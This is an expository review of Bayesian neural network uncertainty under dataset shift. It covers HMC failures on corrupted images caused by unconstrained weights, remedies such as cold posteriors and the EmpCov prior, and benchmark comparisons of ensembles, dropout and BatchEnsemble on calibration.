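Mean-field inference and dropout lose uncertainty that the exact posterior contains. Two studies from 2021 ran HMC on image classifiers to test whether a more accurate posterior predicts better away from the data. They used an enormous amount of compute so that a crude approximation could not explain the results. HMC did very well on ordinary test images but often did worse than a single conventionally trained network on corrupted ones.

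### What HMC gained and lost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) trained a 20-layer network on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran three HMC chains from different starting points on 512 specialized processors and kept 240 weight settings from each chain. Each setting took about an hour and 70,248 passes over the training data. The whole run took more than 60 million passes, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

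The samples are the best available approximation of a large network's posterior, but they are imperfect, and no test can prove that such chains have covered the whole posterior. On ordinary test images, each of the three chains chose the same class as the other two combined about 94% of the time. On corrupted images, this agreement fell to 86%. Some individual weights had clearly not converged. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyzes the published samples and reports that one chain was less robust than the other two to every corruption considered.

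The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog applied at five levels of intensity. The table gives accuracy averaged over 16 kinds of corruption and all five levels. The single network approximates the MAP estimate.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
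| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 75.4% |

HMC also had the best log-likelihood on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, on the similar CIFAR-100 dataset and on a set of film reviews. But corruption reduced its accuracy by almost 19 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other methods. On the most heavily pixelated images, which a person could still easily recognize, HMC's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP estimate.

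HMC was nevertheless good at detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on images from other datasets and measured how often its confidence was lower on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. HMC scored 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), while the deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialized detector did better, especially on house numbers, where it scored 0.991.

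### Weights that the data never constrained

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) set out to explain the loss of accuracy. They found the same pattern in smaller networks, for which an HMC run took hours. The next table gives accuracies for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits.

| Test images | MAP estimate | Mean-field | HMC |
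|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The explanation starts with pixels near the edge of the image, many of which are black in every MNIST training image. A black pixel has a value of zero. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, so the weight on a pixel $k$ that is always black has no effect on any training prediction. The likelihood then doesn't depend on $w_k$. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of all the other weights, which we can call $w_{-k}$, the posterior is

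$$p(w_k,w_{-k}\mid D)=p(w_k)\,p(w_{-k}\mid D)$$

The posterior for $w_k$ is therefore the same as its prior, however many images the network is trained on. The MAP estimate sets $w_k$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is usually zero, while posterior averaging draws $w_k$ from the prior each time it samples a network. The value of $w_k$ has no effect until a corruption makes the pixel nonzero. A MAP weight of zero still removes the pixel's contribution, but each sampled network multiplies the pixel by a random weight and passes the result to the next layer.

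Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training, and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments. If noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to these pixels, their combined contribution to a hidden unit has a standard deviation of about $3\times\sqrt{100}\times 0.1=3$ across the sampled networks. If the rest of the image gives a ReLU unit an input of −1, the unit should be off. Instead, it is on in 37% of the sampled networks, and its average output is 0.76 rather than zero.

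The random contributions average to zero, but the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and keeps positive ones, so the unit's average output rises. Later layers combine many of these disturbed units, so averaging the networks' final predictions doesn't restore the prediction for the clean image.

### From black pixels to any unused direction

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond always-black pixels, which would be easy to remove. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, the data don't constrain the corresponding combination of first-layer weights. For example, if two neighboring pixels always have the same brightness in training, the data don't determine the difference between their weights, and any corruption that makes the pixels differ makes the first layer's output depend on that difference.

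The proof rotates the input coordinates so that the constant combination becomes a single input. The argument for the black pixel then applies to that input. The rotation doesn't change the usual prior, which gives every weight an independent Gaussian with the same variance.

Convolutional networks apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, so a black corner pixel doesn't have a weight of its own. Their robustness depends on whether the pixels within a patch always satisfy some linear relation. This helps explain why a convolutional Bayesian network predicts well on digits shifted sideways but poorly on digits with Gaussian noise. Shifting a digit leaves its patches mostly unchanged, while noise breaks the relations between neighboring pixels.

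To test the explanation, they found the directions in which the MNIST training images vary most and least. In the directions with little or no variation, the weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the spread of the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test images along either the 50 directions of highest variance or the 50 of lowest variance. The two methods were similarly robust to noise in the high-variance directions. Noise in the low-variance directions hardly affected the accuracy of the MAP estimate but greatly reduced that of HMC. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a general weakness of HMC against noise would have appeared in both tests.

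HMC also did worse than the MAP estimate when training data were scarce, even on uncorrupted digits. With 50 training images, HMC's accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 66.4% for MAP. With 1,000 images the two were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%. A small dataset leaves more directions unconstrained, including some along which ordinary test images vary.

This failure thus comes from a lack of posterior contraction, whereas the line fitted to a parabola failed because its posterior contracted around a wrong answer. The hypotheses here include a network that handles the corrupted images reasonably well, namely the MAP estimate. But Bayes' rule does not single it out from the many networks that fit the training data equally well and treat the lit pixels differently, and training on more images with black edges would not change that.

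### How confident the wrong predictions were

Judging whether HMC understates risk requires comparing the fall in its confidence with the fall in its accuracy. Lower accuracy alone isn't enough evidence, because an inaccurate classifier can still be well calibrated.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared the published HMC samples with other methods on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It used a signed version of the expected calibration error, which subtracts confidence from accuracy without taking absolute values, so a negative result means overconfidence.

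| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 59.2% | 0.055 |
| MAP estimate | 68.9% | 0.217 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.3% | 0.075 |

HMC was the least accurate of the three but the best calibrated. Its signed calibration error was −0.054, so its average confidence was about 65%, which implied an error rate of about 35%. The true rate was 41%, so HMC slightly understated the risk of error. The MAP estimate had a true error rate of 31%. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, as is typical of such networks, it implied an error rate of about 9%, less than a third of the true rate.

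Results on individual corruptions are less favorable to HMC. In the original experiment with the large network, HMC's log-likelihood was poor on most corruptions, while its calibration error was sometimes better and sometimes worse than that of the other methods. For the smaller CIFAR-10 network, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that HMC had a better log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP estimate on average, but was much worse than a deep ensemble on both measures under heavy corruption. On the most intense pixelation and impulse noise (random black and white pixels), HMC's posterior average did worse on both measures than the single network given by the MAP estimate.

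Disagreement between the sampled networks helps explain the mixed results. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that individual HMC samples are often extremely confident, even when wrong, but that their averaged predictions are well calibrated on ordinary images because other samples are confident in the right answer. As with the ensembles of ReLU networks discussed earlier, a corruption makes the average uncertain only if it causes the samples to predict different classes.

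### Why less exact methods escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP estimate, so each has weights near zero on pixels that were always black. These weights stay near zero because networks usually start with small weights, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks any that don't help fit the data. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust if they started with small weights, but larger starting weights made them less robust to most corruptions.

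The ensemble's members therefore all treat the edge pixels as irrelevant, even though the training images don't show whether they are. This assumption is right for noise around a handwritten digit, but it could be dangerous for a warning sensor that read zero throughout training, because every member would ignore its first nonzero reading. So the ensemble's accuracy on corrupted images is not evidence that it represents epistemic uncertainty better than HMC.

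As described earlier, mean-field inference is too certain about the difference between the weights of two inputs that are always equal in training. This overconfidence helps its accuracy under corruption, because a corruption that makes the inputs differ exposes less random variation in the weights. It doesn't help when an input is always zero in training, because the data then leave a single weight unconstrained, and mean-field inference can match that weight's prior exactly. This may be why its accuracy on noisy MNIST digits, 62.5%, was between those of HMC and the MAP estimate.

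Models that are linear in their parameters mostly avoid this problem for a better reason. In Bayesian linear regression with a normal prior, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction at every input. The two predictions also agree in Gaussian process regression. Suppose the prior for the linear model's weights has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and a new input departs from the training data by a vector $v$ in directions in which the training inputs never varied. The departure leaves the mean prediction unchanged and adds $v^\top\Sigma_0 v$ to the predictive variance.

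A linear classifier with two classes behaves similarly. Suppose it gives a clean image a score of 4, which is a confidence of 0.98. If lit edge pixels add a random contribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3, the averaged forecast still favors the same class, but with a confidence of about 0.87. But in a deep network, the random weights act before the ReLUs, so they can change the predicted class as well as the confidence.

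### Sharpening the posterior

One possible remedy is a "cold" posterior, which raises the usual posterior to a power greater than one:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},\qquad T<1$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ from its standard value of 1 concentrates the distribution around its peaks. For an unconstrained weight with a normal prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the tempered distribution has variance $T\alpha^2$. In the example with 100 black pixels, a temperature of 0.001 would reduce the standard deviation of their combined contribution from 3 to about 0.09.

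Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried this temperature on noisy MNIST digits and found that HMC became about as robust as a conventionally trained network. They explained the result somewhat differently, by how well each sampled network fits the training data. At a temperature of 1, each sample fits less well than a trained network does. Averaging more than makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. With noise of standard deviation 3, a trained network classified almost 60% of images correctly, and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Cooling both improves the fit of each sample and shrinks the unconstrained weights, so this experiment alone can't separate the two explanations. The test with noise in different directions favors the explanation based on unconstrained weights.

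Cooling helps much less with other corruptions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.01 improved results on some kinds of noise, worsened them on MNIST images with altered brightness or added stripes, and gave no significant gain on average. It also noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Cooling narrows the whole posterior, so it removes useful disagreement between sampled networks as well as the random weights on unused pixels.

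### A prior based on the inputs' covariance

A more targeted remedy changes the prior only in the directions where the training inputs don't vary. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call theirs EmpCov, for empirical covariance. It gives the weights of each first-layer unit the prior

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma^2+\epsilon$. If the inputs never vary in that direction, only $\epsilon$ remains, and the sampled weights stay close to zero. Convolutional networks use the covariance of image patches instead.

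This made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, both on CIFAR-10 and for the fully connected network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it also gave the best log-likelihood and calibration of the Bayesian variants tested. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise.

HMC still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior also did little to help the convolutional MNIST network with brightness and fog, which shift the average value of the whole image. If every pixel rises by $c$, the output of a convolutional filter changes by $c$ times the sum of its weights, and this can switch off the ReLUs that follow. A second prior, which favors filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on brightness and fog but not on Gaussian noise.

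The covariance-based prior can also favor the wrong features. In another experiment, ten pixels in each image revealed the digit's class in the training set but not in the test set. These pixels varied widely in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% with the ordinary prior to 87.0% with EmpCov, and its log-likelihood from −0.60 to −1.15.

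The EmpCov prior improves accuracy by assuming that directions without variation in the training data don't matter. Like the deep ensemble, it would make a network ignore the sensor that had always read zero. Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Zellner's g-prior, a standard choice in regression, does the opposite: it uses the inverse of the covariance matrix and so allows larger weights where the inputs vary less. They suspect that the g-prior suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales, and that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative.

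### Later tests and remedies

Wang and Aitchison reused the large network's HMC samples and confirmed that these samples were less accurate than a deep ensemble at every level of corruption. Their remedy, ShiftMatch, changes the inputs to each layer at test time without changing the posterior. It transforms the features of a batch of corrupted images so that their mean and spatial correlations match those of the training data. In principle, this can completely undo a simple blur.

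At the highest level of corruption, ShiftMatch improved accuracy by 24.6% for HMC and 12.4% for the ensemble, and the two then performed about equally well. The larger gain for HMC fits the mechanism, because matching the correlations removes the unfamiliar variation that the random weights respond to. But the method needs many test images with the same corruption, so it can't help with a single unusual input. It also did poorly on shifted digits. It had little effect on HMC's ability to detect images from CIFAR-100 and slightly improved detection of house numbers.

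The loss of accuracy also appears with more than one sampling program. In *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to guide a sampler that needs less computation than HMC. HMC was generally the least accurate method in their comparison on CIFAR-10-C. Their sampler made predictions similar to HMC's and also lost accuracy sharply as corruption increased.

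*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes the opposite approach to EmpCov. It lets the prior depend on the test inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty increases when the test inputs lie far from the training data. In one illustration, the training inputs hardly vary along one dimension. When the test inputs do vary along it, the prior shifts towards predictors that use it. This would suit the sensor that had always read zero, but it could add unnecessary doubt about a digit surrounded by noise, where it would be right to ignore the edge pixels.

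## Benchmarks of predictive uncertainty under dataset shift

Running HMC on a large network takes more computation than most practitioners have, so they choose among methods that need less. Benchmarks compare these methods by training them on the same data, changing the test inputs and scoring the forecasts. In most benchmarks, averaging the forecasts of several networks gives better accuracy and calibration under shift than using one network. But the average usually becomes overconfident too when the shift is large.

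### The study that set the pattern

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of predictive uncertainty under dataset shift. It tested seven methods on images, text and advertising records: a single network as the baseline, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and two variants that reduced computation by applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

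| Data | Task | Shift | Wholly foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | Rotated or displaced digits | Images of letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Sort small photographs into 10 classes | 80 distorted versions of the test set | House numbers |
| ImageNet | Sort photographs into 1,000 classes | 80 distorted versions of the test set | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Assign posts to 10 newsgroups | Posts from 10 other newsgroups | Sentences from another collection |
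| Criteo | Predict clicks in 37 million advertising records | Random replacement of categories | None |

The 80 distorted versions are the 16 kinds of corruption used in the HMC tests, each at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and uncertainty estimates worsened with shift for every method. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

The next table gives expected calibration errors (ECE) across the 80 versions. The upper quartile is the error exceeded on the worst quarter of them. Ovadia and colleagues could not get full variational inference to work on ImageNet.

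| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Mean-field | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
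| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

The deep ensemble had less than half the single network's calibration error in all four columns, and it was the most accurate method on distorted images. Its extra weights don't seem to explain these results, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium or high distortion. Five networks were enough for most of the gain, though ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

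Averaging over the last layer alone improved results on CIFAR-10 little or not at all. A likely reason is that the sampled networks all share the same features, which is also how Lorsung explained overconfidence in gaps. When a distorted image produces misleading features, every sampled network bases its prediction on them.

The methods ranked differently on MNIST. Mean-field inference was the least accurate on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones, because it was less confident overall and less often confidently wrong. It didn't have this advantage on the harder datasets, so Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings elsewhere.

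Inputs that belong to none of the training classes have no correct label, so a model should be uncertain about all of them. But most of the MNIST classifiers made confident predictions when shown letters. On the text data, only the ensemble was consistently less certain about posts from unfamiliar newsgroups than about those from familiar ones. In another experiment, classifiers trained on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

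### Why temperature scaling stops working

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant chosen on validation data. Those data resemble the training data, so the constant corrects the network's typical overconfidence on similar inputs. Suppose that dividing by 2 is the right correction for a two-class classifier. A score of 4 then gives a confidence of 88% instead of 98%. If blur lowers the accuracy on images with that score to 60%, the confidence is still 88%, because the constant is the same for every input.

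The CIFAR-10 results follow this pattern. On the mildest quarter of the distorted test sets, temperature scaling had a calibration error of at most 0.022, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. At the upper quartile, its error was 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble.

On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the network's forecasts slightly worse. This can happen if a network is underconfident on the validation data, because the scaling then raises its confidence on all inputs, including shifted ones. The table gives Brier scores summed over the two outcomes, click and no click.

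| Method | Median shift | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.366 | 0.395 |

About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a forecaster who ignored the inputs and always gave a 25% chance of a click would score about 0.38. At the median shift, only dropout and the ensemble beat this forecaster. At the upper quartile, no method did, even though averaging had reduced the error.

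Dropout overtook the ensemble once more than 60% of the categories had been replaced at random. The ensemble's advantage on the Brier score and the log-likelihood also didn't extend to calibration error on these data, which was 0.100 for the median shift, compared with 0.097 for the single network.

### Realistic shifts and pretrained models

Distorted photographs and scrambled categories may not resemble the changes that occur when models are used in practice. Seligmann and colleagues, whose comparison with HMC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images appears above, mainly studied six datasets from WILDS, a collection of shifts that arose in real applications. In one task, a model is trained to identify animals in images from some camera traps and tested on images from new locations. In another, it is trained to classify land use from satellite images and tested on images from later years. The other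 tasks were estimating wealth from satellite images, recognizing genetic treatments from images of cells, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of product reviews.

For five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, which is now the usual way to build such a system. They also combined methods, for example by training several networks with dropout and averaging over both the networks and the dropout samples. One method, SWAG, saves a network's weights at intervals during training and fits a bell-shaped distribution to them. The table shows results for photographs of 182 animal species at new locations.

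| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.140 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4% | 0.053 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 71.8% | 0.097 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 0.117 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 0.019 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 76.2% | 0.033 |
| Ensemble of dropout models | 76.3% | 0.014 |

These results agree with Ovadia and colleagues' results for ensembles. On all the image tasks, ensembles were more accurate than single-network methods and usually much better calibrated. The two studies differ on last-layer methods. Ovadia and colleagues found that these did little for CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, whereas Seligmann and colleagues found that they often improved fine-tuned networks with little extra computation.

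The results were different on the two text tasks, for which Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles were no more accurate than their individual members and almost never better calibrated. Mean-field inference on the last layer was the most accurate method, but on the product reviews it was significantly more overconfident than a single network.

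Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of the image ensembles did too and still performed well. The researchers suggest that the task and the architecture also matter, and note that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT. Today's language models are far larger, so the failure of ensembles and the success of mean-field inference may not hold for them.

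### Less confident or better calibrated

Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembling reliably lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the individual models were overconfident. The table illustrates this with their CIFAR-10 results, comparing ordinary images with the most heavily corrupted ones. It uses the signed calibration error, which is negative for overconfidence. The falls in accuracy and average confidence are calculated from the published scores.

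| Method | Signed error, ordinary | Signed error, corrupted | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.045 | −0.217 | 24 points | 6 points |
| Deep ensemble | +0.003 | −0.075 | 21 points | 13 points |
| SWAG | +0.042 | −0.012 | 23 points | 17 points |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | +0.099 | +0.082 | 21 points | 20 points |

SWAG was underconfident on clean images. Corruption lowered its confidence by less than its accuracy, so the two nearly matched on corrupted images. Stronger corruption would probably have made it overconfident. HMC went from underconfident to overconfident, with its accuracy minus its confidence falling from +0.068 to −0.054. The confidence of an ensemble of SWAG models fell more in line with its accuracy than SWAG's did, but the ensemble had a larger calibration error because it was underconfident on both clean and corrupted images.

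Under dataset shift, confidence fell by less than accuracy for every method in this comparison. The calibration error at a single level of shift therefore depends on both how the method responds to shift and how its confidence compared with its accuracy beforehand. Separating these two effects requires results at several levels of shift.

### Regression under shift

Most benchmarks use classification, where confidence cannot exceed 1 and the possible answers are known in advance. In regression, the error can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data.

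In the wealth-estimation task, Seligmann and colleagues measured how often the true value fell inside the model's prediction intervals and compared this with the stated probability, averaged over ten probability levels. On the shifted test set, the single network's intervals contained the true value 38 percentage points less often than stated. The deep ensemble reduced this shortfall to 28 points. Much of the shortfall was already present on ordinary test data, where the figures were 35 and 23 points. The networks assumed a fixed noise level of 0.1, while their typical errors under shift were about 0.5.

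Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, found a larger gain from averaging in temperature forecasts. Their models were gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine thousands of simple rules, so the benefits of averaging are not confined to neural networks. They grouped the forecasts by stated uncertainty and measured the gap between each group's typical error and its stated standard deviation, as a fraction of that standard deviation. This gap averaged 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for an ensemble of ten. If both models were overconfident in every group, the single model's errors were on average about 4.6 times as large as stated and the ensemble's about twice as large.

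Of these benchmarks, the one in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an extrapolation region. BatchEnsemble is a form of ensemble that needs less computation than a standard one. For each dataset, the researchers picked the two most influential numerical features and removed from the training set every record in the top or bottom 2.5% of either feature. These extreme records made up roughly half of the test set. The table shows the results for California house prices, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

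| Method | Epistemic variance, ordinary test | Epistemic variance, with extremes | Total stated variance, with extremes | Mean squared error, with extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.29 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.03 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.03 |

All three averaging methods predicted much higher uncertainty on the extreme records, as they should, but the size of the increase was unreliable. The deep ensemble's predicted variance was about 13 times its mean squared error, so on average it greatly overestimated its uncertainty, while the single network underestimated its own almost sevenfold. Both kinds of ensemble made far smaller errors than the single network.

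On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, the same procedure hardly changed the epistemic variance of any method. Errors didn't grow either, so there was no increase in error for the variance to signal. Removing the extremes of a feature creates a region where the model must extrapolate, but predictions there go wrong only if the relation between input and outcome is hard to extrapolate.

### Two verdicts on a cheaper ensemble

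A deep ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation and storage as a single network. BatchEnsemble reduces this by giving all members the same weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $k$ has only two short vectors of its own, $r_k$ and $s_k$, and uses the weights

$$W_k = W\circ r_k s_k^\top$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten separate members would need 10 million weights. With BatchEnsemble they need 1.02 million.

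In tests by Blørstad and colleagues, BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble overall on tabular and time-series data and clearly beat dropout. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for images in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* They followed Ovadia and colleagues' protocol on CIFAR-10 and its most heavily corrupted version, with these results.

| Method | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, corrupted | Mutual information, corrupted |
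|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble did little better than a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even on badly corrupted images. On MNIST, the members had almost identical weights and predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that the sets of weights BatchEnsemble can represent are a vanishingly small part of those available to separate networks. This restriction alone doesn't explain the failure on images, since it also applied in the tests on tabular data.

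Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the shared weights of convolutional networks keep BatchEnsemble's members from differing enough. But they acknowledge that this doesn't explain the MNIST result, which came from a network without convolutions. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported good results on images. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute those results largely to wider and deeper networks trained for longer. BatchEnsemble may therefore need spare capacity for its members to diverge, though neither study tested this directly.

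In the same experiment, a full deep ensemble was still overconfident on the corrupted images, where its accuracy was 57.5%. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78%, which implies an error rate of 22% when the true rate was 42%. The single network's confidence implied an error rate of 12% when its true rate was 44%. Averaging brought the implied risk closer to the true risk, but it was still only about half as large.

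### How stable the rankings are

Two papers from April 2026 question whether benchmark rankings are reliable when training data are scarce. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew 50 random training sets of each size from five regression datasets and trained six methods on each. They scored the forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the outcome. They used the 50 results to calculate the probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble.

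| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Building energy | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

Neither dropout nor the ensemble was consistently better. On the energy data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200. The ensemble was better on the yacht data but worse on the robot-arm data.

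A real difference may not show up in a single comparison. With 50 examples from the synthetic dataset, Zhan and colleagues were practically certain that dropout had the better average score. But scores varied so much between training sets that dropout would score better in only 72% of new experiments with one training set.

The companion paper *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the score from a single run can be from the average over 50 runs. Among single networks that also predict their own noise level, the worst case was on Seoul bicycle rental data with 100 training examples. The typical deviation there was 94% of the average score, and only 6% of runs came within 10% of the average. Dropout's typical deviation stayed below 20% on the same data.

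More training data didn't always make scores more stable. On the robot-arm data, the scores of single networks and deep ensembles varied most with 500 examples, not with the smallest training sets. This instability didn't appear in classification, and a modified training loss removed most of it, so it seems to come partly from how these networks learn the noise level.

Neither paper tests dataset shift, and both use small networks with at most 2,000 training examples. They therefore don't overturn the results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or the WILDS images, where training sets are much larger and several studies have found that ensembles help. They matter more for experiments on small tabular datasets. When Seligmann and colleagues repeated the test that holds out the middle of the UCI Energy data, mean-field inference had an average log-likelihood of −64, compared with −4 for the deep ensemble,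 but the 95% confidence interval for the mean-field result was ±79.

### What the scores leave out

The choice of shift affects which method performs best. Distortions such as noise and blur leave the right answer unchanged, so they favor models that ignore unfamiliar variation in the input. Deep ensembles have this advantage over HMC, as described above. A benchmark with only distortions would never penalize a model for ignoring variation that matters, such as the warning sensor's first nonzero reading. The WILDS tasks are more realistic, but they cover only shifts for which someone has collected and labeled the new data.

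Averages can also hide the most serious errors. On the California house prices, the single network had the best calibration score of the four methods, even though its mean squared error was about nine times that of the ensembles. The calibration score measures how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals, not how far outside, so a method can score well and still have a large squared error if a few of its predictions are very wrong.

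Breaking the results down by group can expose such failures. Seligmann and colleagues scored each toxic-comment classifier on the demographic group it handled worst. For that group, a single network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points, and ensembling barely changed this gap. For the animal photographs, they also reported a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and weights every species equally. The deep ensemble was 75% accurate but scored only 0.31 because it did badly on rare species.

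A poor score also doesn't show why a method did badly. Seligmann and colleagues initially included Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images, and saw a large drop in performance on the shifted test set. Much of the drop came from batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal signals using averages recorded during training. When they used averages from the test images instead, the drop disappeared. The problem had little to do with how any of the methods represented uncertainty, and Seligmann and colleagues left the dataset out of the main comparison.

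A good score also doesn't show that a method has captured all the epistemic uncertainty. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) asked why ensembles do so well. They gave the training examples random weights, trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset, and split the disagreement among all the networks into a part caused by the changes in the data and a part caused by the random starting points and order of training. The second part, which is the part a deep ensemble measures, was usually larger.

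The theory connecting this disagreement to Bayesian mutual information assumes that one of the model's hypotheses is true. Jain and Bates's explanation of why ensembles succeed therefore covers only cases where the hypotheses are adequate. An ensemble of straight lines fitted to the parabola would show no epistemic uncertainty, because every training run would produce the same line.

Comparing methods on the same architecture can sometimes narrow down the cause of overconfidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Zamyatin and colleagues, the separately trained networks of a deep ensemble disagreed about corrupted images while BatchEnsemble's members did not, so BatchEnsemble had lost uncertainty that the architecture could express. The deep ensemble's overconfidence is harder to explain. Its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, or training may find only some of the networks that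 fit the data. Its calibration error of 0.206 is consistent with both explanations, but more varied training runs would help only if the second is correct.

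## Uncertainty estimates tested in science and medicine

Scientists and doctors often apply a model to conditions that its training data don't cover, because data on those conditions are expensive or don't exist yet. Several studies have compared the model's stated uncertainty with its actual errors in such cases, and found that the uncertainty often rises where the model is wrong, but by too little.

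### Turbulence on an unfamiliar geometry

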